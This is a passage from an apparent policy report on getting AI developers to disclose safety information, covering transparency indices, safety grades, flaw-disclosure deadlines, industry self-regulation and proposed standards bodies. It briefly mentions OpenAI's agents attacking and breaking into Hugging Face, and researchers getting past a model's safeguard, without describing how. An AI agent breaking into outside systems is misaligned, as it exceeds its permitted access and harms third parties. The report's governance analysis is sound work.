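Such meetings can also do harm. People might pass on ideas for building more powerful systems, so Guest and colleagues advise organisers to ban technical specifics and keep the discussion fairly conceptual. They also advise against focusing on military uses, because this encourages people to think about winning. Participants' careers may also suffer if others at home accuse them of helping an adversary.

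Chinese participants will probably have closer ties to their government than American participants will, which may limit what they can say. Chatham House warns that politicians can co-opt or reframe supposedly independent expertise. A friendly meeting is therefore weak evidence of what a government or company will do. It can still correct a mistaken belief that nobody on the other side cares about safety, and it costs very little compared with an arms race.

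### Can private exchange replace public disclosure?

The main objection to confidential sharing is that companies may use it instead of telling the public. A developer could report a serious failure to its competitors and call this transparency, without telling customers, legislators or independent researchers. The companies would learn from one another's mistakes but avoid the pressure that makes them fix the worst ones. NASA has a related worry that an airline running its own reporting scheme may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad.

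Defenders can reply that the alternative is often not sharing the work at all. One commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that companies' legal and communications staff might let researchers share sensitive safety work with other labs even when they would never let them publish it. The commenter also notes that the Forum's full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how, or whether, anyone enforces it.

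The reply works only if companies use the private channel to share information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Aviation mostly meets this condition. People who report to NASA must still file any reports that other rules require, the scheme's protection doesn't cover accidents, and anyone can search the database of anonymous reports. The Forum's exchange has no comparable public output, so the objection to it is much stronger.

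AI companies could follow aviation by reporting near misses and the working details of jailbreaks confidentially, while publishing the results of their main safety tests and any incidents that harm outsiders. The Forum could also publish how many reports it receives in each category, how many members contribute, and how many reports lead to a fix. None of these figures would help an attacker or reveal which company made a mistake.

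## Public scores, campaigns and disclosure deadlines

Confidential channels make it safer for a company to share information, while public scores put pressure on secretive companies by letting customers, journalists and staff compare them with their competitors. Outsiders can publish a score without the company's consent, so scores can cover organisations that haven't joined any group or signed any agreement.

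A score is meant to work in five steps:

1. The scorers choose indicators, which are specific questions such as whether a developer has published its risk thresholds.
2. They collect evidence from public documents, questionnaires or both.
3. They send each company a draft, so that it can correct mistakes or publish something new to earn a better score.
4. They publish the results side by side.
5. Customers, investors, journalists or employees react, and the companies change what they do.

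The scorers control only the first four steps. How far a company raises its score also depends on which part of the scale people react to. In an invented example, a company scores 15 out of 100, and every extra 10 points costs it $2 million in staff time and lost secrets. Scoring below 30 costs it $8 million in bad press and lost customers, while scoring above 70 brings in $5 million of new business. The company gains by going from 15 to 30, which costs $3 million and saves $8 million. It stops there because going from 30 to 70 would cost another $8 million and bring in only $5 million. If customers cared more about openness and a score above 70 brought in $10 million, the company would keep going.

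### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers wrote reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond to their initial scores, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. Some of that gain came from companies clarifying what they had already published, but the exchange also gave them a reason to disclose more.

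IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The five Frontier Model Forum members the researchers scored were all in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one, like the company that stops at 30 in the example above. The researchers had no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

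The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests. The four developers that focus on business customers averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. But one of those four, Amazon, scored only 39, so selling to businesses doesn't guarantee openness.

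IBM's score also doesn't show that a frontier developer could disclose as much without giving away more to competitors. IBM told the researchers that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and competitors would probably learn much less from its details than from those of OpenAI's best model. IBM also closely followed the example answers the researchers supplied. This is legitimate if its answers are true, but it shows that a high score depends partly on effort spent on the index.

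All 100 indicators count equally, so disclosing how much water training used adds as much to a developer's score as disclosing the results of a risk test. The five risk indicators are more useful than the total score for judging safety. OpenAI and Anthropic met three of them each, and Google and Meta met one each. Only four of the 13 developers both tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it.

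The index also led companies to give reasons for their secrecy. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Google said that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors.

### Why the average fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies published new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. Much of the 2024 rise therefore reflects companies disclosing more when asked, although some of these disclosures only confirmed that a practice, such as using human labour to create data, didn't apply to the company.

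Most of the 17-point drop in the average score in 2025 came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22.

The six-point drop may not show that companies became more secretive. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, revised 36 and left nine unchanged. Anthropic and Mistral submitted their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports written by the researchers scored about half as high as those written by companies. Part of that gap exists because companies that submit reports are more open anyway. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights, companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

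However, some companies became less transparent in some ways. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider for the index, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta went from first to last, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Without a comparison group of unscored companies, nobody can tell how much the index contributed to any of these changes.

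The 2025 edition still seemed to be the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results. Other researchers have begun to reuse its indicators. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of them to 41 entries from 17 model families. Applying the same indicators to successive models is a better way to detect a retreat from transparency, but this audit covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

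Companies can also avoid the index by refusing to participate. The researchers contacted 23 developers, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part and received no score. A secretive company may prefer no score to a published score of 20. Scorers can remove this incentive to refuse by scoring important companies whether or not they cooperate, as Wan and colleagues did with xAI.

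### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades how carefully companies behave as well as what they disclose. For its summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

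| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the survey | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No | 26 |
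| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No | 32 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No | 18 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, though its grade rose only from D to D+. The reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risk. Meta may have made these changes in response to earlier grades, but it was also facing legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

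xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also got an F for current harms, a domain in which the institute had just added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

This index relies more on judgement than the transparency index does. Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Small gaps, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba, mean little. The grades use evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

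Two of the indicators are easy to criticise. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. The other gives them credit for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A developer could take safety seriously and reject that policy. Removing both indicators would probably leave Anthropic at the top and Mistral at the bottom, but it would make the grades harder to dismiss as a test of agreement with the institute.

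Mistral told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey. Developers of open models took four of the bottom five places on the institute's index, but on the transparency index they averaged about 50 points, compared with about 35 for closed developers.

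In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects, but no winter edition newer than the one from December 2025. It is therefore too early to know how companies responded to the summer grades.

### What ratings do to the companies rated

Environmental ratings provide better causal evidence. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies around the time KLD, an agency advising socially minded investors, began rating many more of them. They compared subsequent toxic emissions at companies that received poor ratings with those at companies that received better ratings or none.

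The poorly rated companies improved more than the others. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those with cheap ways to cut emissions. Chatterji and Toffel measured emissions instead of later ratings, so a company couldn't produce this result just by learning how to get a better rating from KLD. But companies reported their own emissions to the government, and the poorly rated ones may have had more room to improve.

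If AI companies respond similarly, a bad grade should be most effective at getting them to correct omissions that are easy to fix, such as a missing whistleblowing policy, and much less effective at getting them to delay a profitable model. It may also have more effect on companies that expect a regulator to take an interest.

Ratings can also make behaviour worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who thought the adjustment inadequate could protect a good record by refusing the sickest patients. When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed specialists in Pennsylvania, 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

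New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by about 41% between 1989 and 1992, but hospitals had also begun to record more illnesses. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Some of this increase was probably better record-keeping, but making patients look sicker also improves a surgeon's adjusted results.

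David Dranove and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country, including patients who never had surgery. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals but also led hospitals and surgeons to select healthier patients for surgery. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The study covers only the first few years, so later report cards may have done better.

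A developer that loses points whenever it finds a dangerous capability has a reason to use an easy test or stop looking, just as a doctor scored on patient outcomes has a reason to refuse sick patients. Scorers should give credit for running a demanding test and reporting the result, even when the result is bad. They should lower the grade if the company then releases the model without adequate safeguards.

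### Publishing a flaw after a deadline

Software security researchers have a stronger way to press a company that would rather say nothing. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing it. The vendor can fix the flaw before then, but it can't stop publication by ignoring the report. Since 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has normally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has allowed 90 days since 2014.

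Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus. A vendor that hadn't yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day once the flaw was public. Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish early, so the estimate could partly reflect differences between the flaws, but the result held in a second dataset.

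Vendors also seem to hurry before a deadline. They took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. But vendors may have been getting faster anyway, and the figures come from Project Zero itself, which sets the deadline.

Publishing a security flaw can also help attackers. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Microsoft complained that enforcing the deadline so rigidly could harm its customers. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix on the way. This kept most of the pressure on vendors while avoiding the needless risk of publishing a flaw just before its fix.

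AI researchers could use the same method for jailbreaks and other flaws in safeguards, but they would first need somewhere to send their reports. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none of the transparency index's seven indicators on monitoring after release. Two of these cover whether a company has a clear process for outsiders to report flaws and whether it discloses its policy on legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith.

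A model is also harder to fix than an ordinary program. A developer may block one form of a jailbreak quickly but need months to fix the underlying weakness, and it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. At the deadline, researchers could therefore publish what kind of flaw they found, how serious it is and whether the company responded, but withhold instructions for exploiting it. This would put less pressure on the company than full publication, but it's the right compromise when the flaw could help someone make a weapon.

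### Campaigns against one company at a time

Animal welfare groups used a different method to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They typically chose one company and privately asked it to pledge to stop by a set date. If it refused, they organised protests, advertisements and complaints to its executives until it agreed. Then they ended the campaign and approached a competitor, which could see that a similar company had agreed and what happened to companies that refused.

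A campaign against one company has two advantages over a ranking. The company knows exactly what to do to end the pressure, whereas some company always comes last in a ranking. Campaigners can also put all their resources into one target, so even a small group may be able to do a large company more harm than the concession would.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that The Humane League founded to run such campaigns, compiles the main data on whether companies keep their pledges. It reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled about 89% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2023. The coalition has an interest in showing that its campaigns work, and it relies heavily on companies' own reports.

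Official American figures give some independent support. About 40% of the country's laying hens were cage-free by early 2024, up from less than 15% in 2016. But several states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens over that period, so the rise can't all be due to the pledges. The 89% also leaves out pledges that weren't yet due, including many of the hardest. McDonald's met its American pledge about two years early, whereas the supermarket chain Kroger replaced its target of 100% by 2025 with one of about 70% by 2030.

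Campaigners kept checking after companies had pledged, which probably helped. They also had hundreds of similar companies to choose from and could build momentum by starting with those that were easier to persuade. There are only about ten frontier developers, and they would sometimes have to give up far more than the extra cost of cage-free eggs.

In June 2025 the protest group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised. Google said it was keeping its commitments. A few dozen protesters put little pressure on a company of that size, and a campaign that reached its large business customers would have a better chance of success.

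### Companies that ignore bad grades

A low grade can be harmless to a company whose customers care only about price and performance. It may even help a company that wants to be seen as opposing its more cautious rivals. Sending such a company another questionnaire is unlikely to change much, but the other methods may still work.

Outsiders can test open models without permission. Researchers could download a model from DeepSeek or Mistral, test it for dangerous capabilities and send the company the results 45 days before publishing them. The company could correct mistakes or publish its own tests first. If it did nothing, the public would still see the results. This approach can't reveal a missing decision procedure, an internal incident or an unreleased model, because outsiders have nothing to test.

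A campaign needs someone who can penalise the company. Mistral sells to European businesses and public bodies, so campaigners could ask a few of its largest customers to require a published safety framework before they renew their contracts. That demand is precise and fairly easy to meet, and Mistral could still argue that open models need different safeguards. DeepSeek is less exposed because anyone can use its open models without a contract with it. The companies that host those models for paying customers may be easier to influence.

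xAI is in some ways the most discouraging case. It took part in earlier editions of the safety index, received a D in winter 2025 and then stopped answering. Its silence may have had nothing to do with the grade, but scorers shouldn't assume that a company will keep cooperating with people who criticise it. It also already has a published framework, so a campaign for one would achieve nothing. A better demand would be a rule stating who must stop a release when a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds. Outsiders could read such a rule, but they would need access to the company's records to know whether anyone followed it.

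## Industry bodies with and without sanctions

People who score AI companies from outside mostly have to work from documents. An industry body can inspect its members, because companies can agree to inspection when they join, and it can punish those that fall short. Some industry bodies do both, while others improve every member's reputation equally, regardless of how it behaves.

### What members get and what they owe

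In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski analyse such bodies as clubs. A club gives its members something outsiders lack, such as a better reputation, cheaper insurance or lighter government inspection. In return, members accept duties that cost them money. Companies will stay out if the duties cost more than membership is worth, and they may join and skip the duties if nobody checks.

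Suppose, using invented numbers, that the club's label is worth $10 million a year to each member. Following the rules costs $6 million a year and pretending to follow them costs $1 million, so an honest member gains $4 million and a pretender gains $9 million. If customers notice the pretending and the label's value falls to $5 million, honest members lose $1 million a year and leave, while pretenders still gain $4 million and stay.

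Suppose the club catches a pretender with probability q, takes away its label and fines it F million dollars. At the original value of the label, pretending is then worth 9 − q(10 + F), so honesty is more profitable when q is above 5/(10 + F). The club has to catch more than half of cheats if it only expels them, but just over one in five if it also fines them $15 million. Inspections do not deter cheating if the club lets the cheats it catches keep the label and pay no fine.

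A voluntary club also can't set rules that cost more to follow than its label is worth. If following these rules cost $11 million, no honest company would join. A company with a bad reputation may gain the most from a respectable label, so a club without checks may mainly attract the companies that least deserve the label.

### Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned most of the business. Canada's chemical industry association launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American association adopted it in 1988.

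American members had to take part to stay in the association. They accepted principles and detailed codes on matters such as preventing accidents, cutting pollution and talking to neighbours. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report, and in the programme's first decade the association did not expel any member for breaking the codes.

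Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members, as theory predicts for clubs that don't check their members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

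Members had chosen to join and tended to be large and well known, so they might have improved slowly for reasons other than membership. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for members' choice to join in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions. The estimate depends on how well the statistical correction worked, but two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

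The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In a companion study covering 1988 to 2010, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Even a weak club may help companies do what is already in their interest, by giving them a procedure and someone to share experience with.

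Investors apparently gave the chemical industry credit for Responsible Care. Michael Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. Investors may have been right about accidents, but members gained this protection while doing no better on pollution.

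In the mid-2000s the American association made certification by outside auditors compulsory. There is much less evidence about the programme with certification. The accident study mostly covers the earlier period and includes only several years of certification, so it can't isolate the effect. The association also began publishing more about individual members' performance around the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable.

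There are two reasons to expect only a modest improvement from certification. Auditors check whether a company has a working management system, with goals, procedures and people responsible for them, but they do not certify that its pollution is low. The company also hires the auditor. Certification makes it harder for a company to do nothing, but one with excellent paperwork can still get mediocre results.

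Expulsion may matter more. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in 2003 and found that more polluting companies tended to join Responsible Care. The forest industry's programme did not show this pattern, and its association had expelled members that failed to comply. This fits the theory, but four programmes are too few to confirm it.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

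On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year America's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Every American company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Joseph Rees gives the fullest account of its early years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

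Roughly every two years, INPO begins an inspection of each plant with a visit of about two weeks. The team of perhaps 20 people combines INPO staff with peers on loan from other utilities. They watch operators at work, interview staff and look for gaps between the plant's practice and INPO's standards. A shift supervisor from another company is hard to fool about how a control room should run, and also takes useful ideas back to their own plant.

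The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and the company responds with a plan for fixing the problems. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the report and the rating from the public, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives each plant's rating. An executive whose plant was rated poorly had to face colleagues who knew that a serious accident there could shut down their own plants.

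A bad rating also costs money. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. If a company still won't act, INPO can go to its board, suspend its membership or turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a reactor to shut down. Rees thought that INPO's influence depended heavily on the possibility that the NRC would step in.

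The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports his view. INPO had criticised the plant's standards for years, but visits, ratings and embarrassment in front of peers had failed to make the owner, Philadelphia Electric, do much about them. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO became much more effective after the shutdown. It reviewed the company's recovery plans, and in January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company that its basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and probably wouldn't. Pate could be this blunt, and the board had to listen, because the company was paying for replacement electricity every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant. Soon afterwards, the company's president resigned and its chairman announced his retirement. The plant reopened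 in 1989.

Across the industry, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators were gaining experience. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Inspections by both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

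### Why the results may have differed

The obvious difference between the two programmes is their sanctions. INPO could make a bad plant more expensive to run, and the regulator backing INPO could close the plant. Responsible Care could in principle expel a member, but the member would have kept its factories, customers and permits.

Nuclear companies were also more exposed to one another's mistakes. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. A competitor's disaster may bring a chemical company stricter rules or a worse reputation, but the company doesn't have to help pay the victims.

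Competition was also weaker in nuclear power than in chemicals. In the 1980s most utilities were local monopolies that could usually pass approved costs on to customers, so they had little to lose by showing engineers from other utilities how they worked. They also ran fairly similar plants, so one set of standards suited them all. Chemical companies sold thousands of different products, often in competition with one another.

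The two cases differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences mattered. Responsible Care was also put through a demanding comparison with companies outside it. INPO never has been, and a similar test might have shown that it contributed less than its admirers think. People also discuss these two cases partly because they contrast so neatly.

The oil industry has tried to copy INPO. A presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. It acknowledged that oil companies compete and guard their technology in a way that nuclear utilities don't. It also warned against placing the body under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby. The industry then set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that institute.

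### How FINRA can punish its members

Unlike both programmes, FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal, leaves brokers no real choice about joining. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the government, and in 1983 it required nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong to one. For ordinary brokers that association is now FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels generally has to close.

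FINRA writes rules for its members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve most of them. When FINRA suspects a violation, it can demand documents and testimony, and bar people from the industry for refusing. It then offers a settlement or brings the case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the member. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million over service failures and misleading information, and ordered it to compensate customers.

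In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't make such a decision without government review. An AI body with the power to force a developer out of the market would presumably face the same challenge, so a law creating it would need to let the government review such decisions before they took effect.

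### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an AI standards body in July 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that would test frontier models for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis wanted the body to renew its tests every quarter because they would quickly become outdated, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026).

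The body would begin as a voluntary club, with developers submitting models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, companies could offer frontier models in the United States only if the models passed. This rule would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to start-ups or academic systems. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

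Hassabis expected companies to volunteer because it would be prestigious to have a model the body considered worth testing. That prestige might attract a young company that wants recognition as a frontier developer, but it would do little for OpenAI or Meta, which already have that recognition.

Predictability would be a more valuable benefit. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary placed export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules to follow. Under Hassabis's plan, the company would have known the tests in advance and could have fixed later flaws through an agreed process. But as TechCentral points out, the government could still impose export controls,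 so passing the tests would not guarantee that a model stayed available.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubted that the voluntary stage would work, noting that international standards bodies in finance had succeeded because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's second stage would come closer to this, but he did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

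The plan also depended on a government that was divided over it. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts in August, became chair of Google DeepMind and said he would spend more time on policy. The government-backed version of the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

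Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to continue without the government. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had confirmed nine days earlier that it was working on a standards body with the other two, but most details of the plan come from unnamed people who knew about it.

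The Authority does not appear to have formally launched by early December 2026. It therefore has three intended founders but no confirmed membership list, and its powers are still proposals. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the most detailed account of what it would do:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
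- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members thought it might not have enough resources. The group had also discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, but had not yet approached all of them.

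Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the Authority's first round of assessments. They could come under its standards later if their models passed a capability threshold, which the Authority would set itself. Enforcement powers are the most important part of a body modelled on FINRA, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the Authority's were not set out.

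| Feature | Responsible Care before compulsory certification | INPO | Standards Authority as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Members of the trade association; other companies could stay out | Every company running a commercial reactor | Three founders; others undecided |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | INPO staff and peers visit the plant | Outside testers and certified auditors; its own testing undecided |
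| Who learns the results | The association | The company, other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | Undecided |
| Cost of a bad result | Some embarrassment among peers | Embarrassment, higher premiums and pressure from the board | None announced |
| Last resort | Expulsion, which the association did not use | The NRC can close the plant | None announced |
| Competition between members | Often strong | Weak in the 1980s | Very strong |
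| Cost of another member's disaster | Worse reputation and possible new rules | The same, plus a compulsory payment towards damages | Worse reputation and possible new rules |

The plan looks more like Responsible Care than INPO on sanctions and competition. It improves on the original Responsible Care by including outside testers and auditors from the start. It also seems less likely to attract the worst performers first, since its three founders received the top three grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. But the companies with the worst grades would then be outside the plan, and membership would mostly certify companies that already come closest to following the norms.

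It is less clear whether AI companies are hostages of each other. The restrictions on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face both led to calls for industry-wide rules. But a developer that has to withdraw a model may lose customers to its rivals, which a nuclear utility in the 1980s didn't have to fear. AI companies therefore have some reason to want their competitors to be safe, but they may also benefit when a competitor has a safety failure.

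The signatories of the White House accord will probably choose their first auditors before the Authority has certified any. In early December the six signatories, including Meta and SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. If the Authority launches, it could start by publishing what an acceptable audit must cover and saying which of these auditors meet the standard.

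The government might still help the Authority enforce its standards. 李 reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. Until a law gives such a body power over developers, its members could create a penalty by contract. Each could deposit, say, $100 million with an independent trustee and lose part of it if an outside arbitrator found a serious breach. The members could also agree in advance that the Authority would tell the Commerce Department about any serious danger a company refused to fix, much as INPO can turn to the NRC.

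A contract would need fair procedures, because competitors that punish one another risk breaking antitrust law. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off two brokers' connections to its members without a hearing, even though the Exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members. The Authority would have no such duty, so it would be safer to leave decisions about penalties to an arbitrator with no ties to any developer. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so Meta, DeepSeek or Mistral could avoid the penalty by staying out, unless insurers or large customers insisted on membership.

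## Public pledges and whether companies keep them

A company can make a public pledge in an afternoon without waiting for anyone, while an industry body takes months to set up and its members have to agree on who will inspect them. AI companies have made dozens of pledges since 2023, and hardly any carried a penalty for breaking them.

### What a pledge can do without a penalty

A pledge gives critics a text to quote. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises about openness that it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The dispute was over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which PauseAI had also protested about that June. Google had published a short model card for it about three weeks after release. Google denied breaking any promise. Without the Seoul pledge, the politicians would first have had to argue that a company owes the public a model card at all.

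A pledge can also lead other companies to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he encourages this by asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice at Anthropic to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

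This is Amodei's account of his own influence, and he gives no figures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, though they might still adopt it, at least until they noticed the mistake.

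Whether a company keeps an unenforced pledge depends partly on how likely outsiders are to notice a breach. Suppose a pledge costs $10 million to keep, and a public breach would cost the company $30 million in lost staff and customers. The company saves money by keeping the pledge if the chance of exposure is above one in three. If the cost of keeping it later rises to $50 million, the company saves money by breaking it even if exposure is certain. This example suggests that companies will keep cheap, visible promises and abandon expensive ones, whatever they intended when they made them.

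### The 2023 White House commitments

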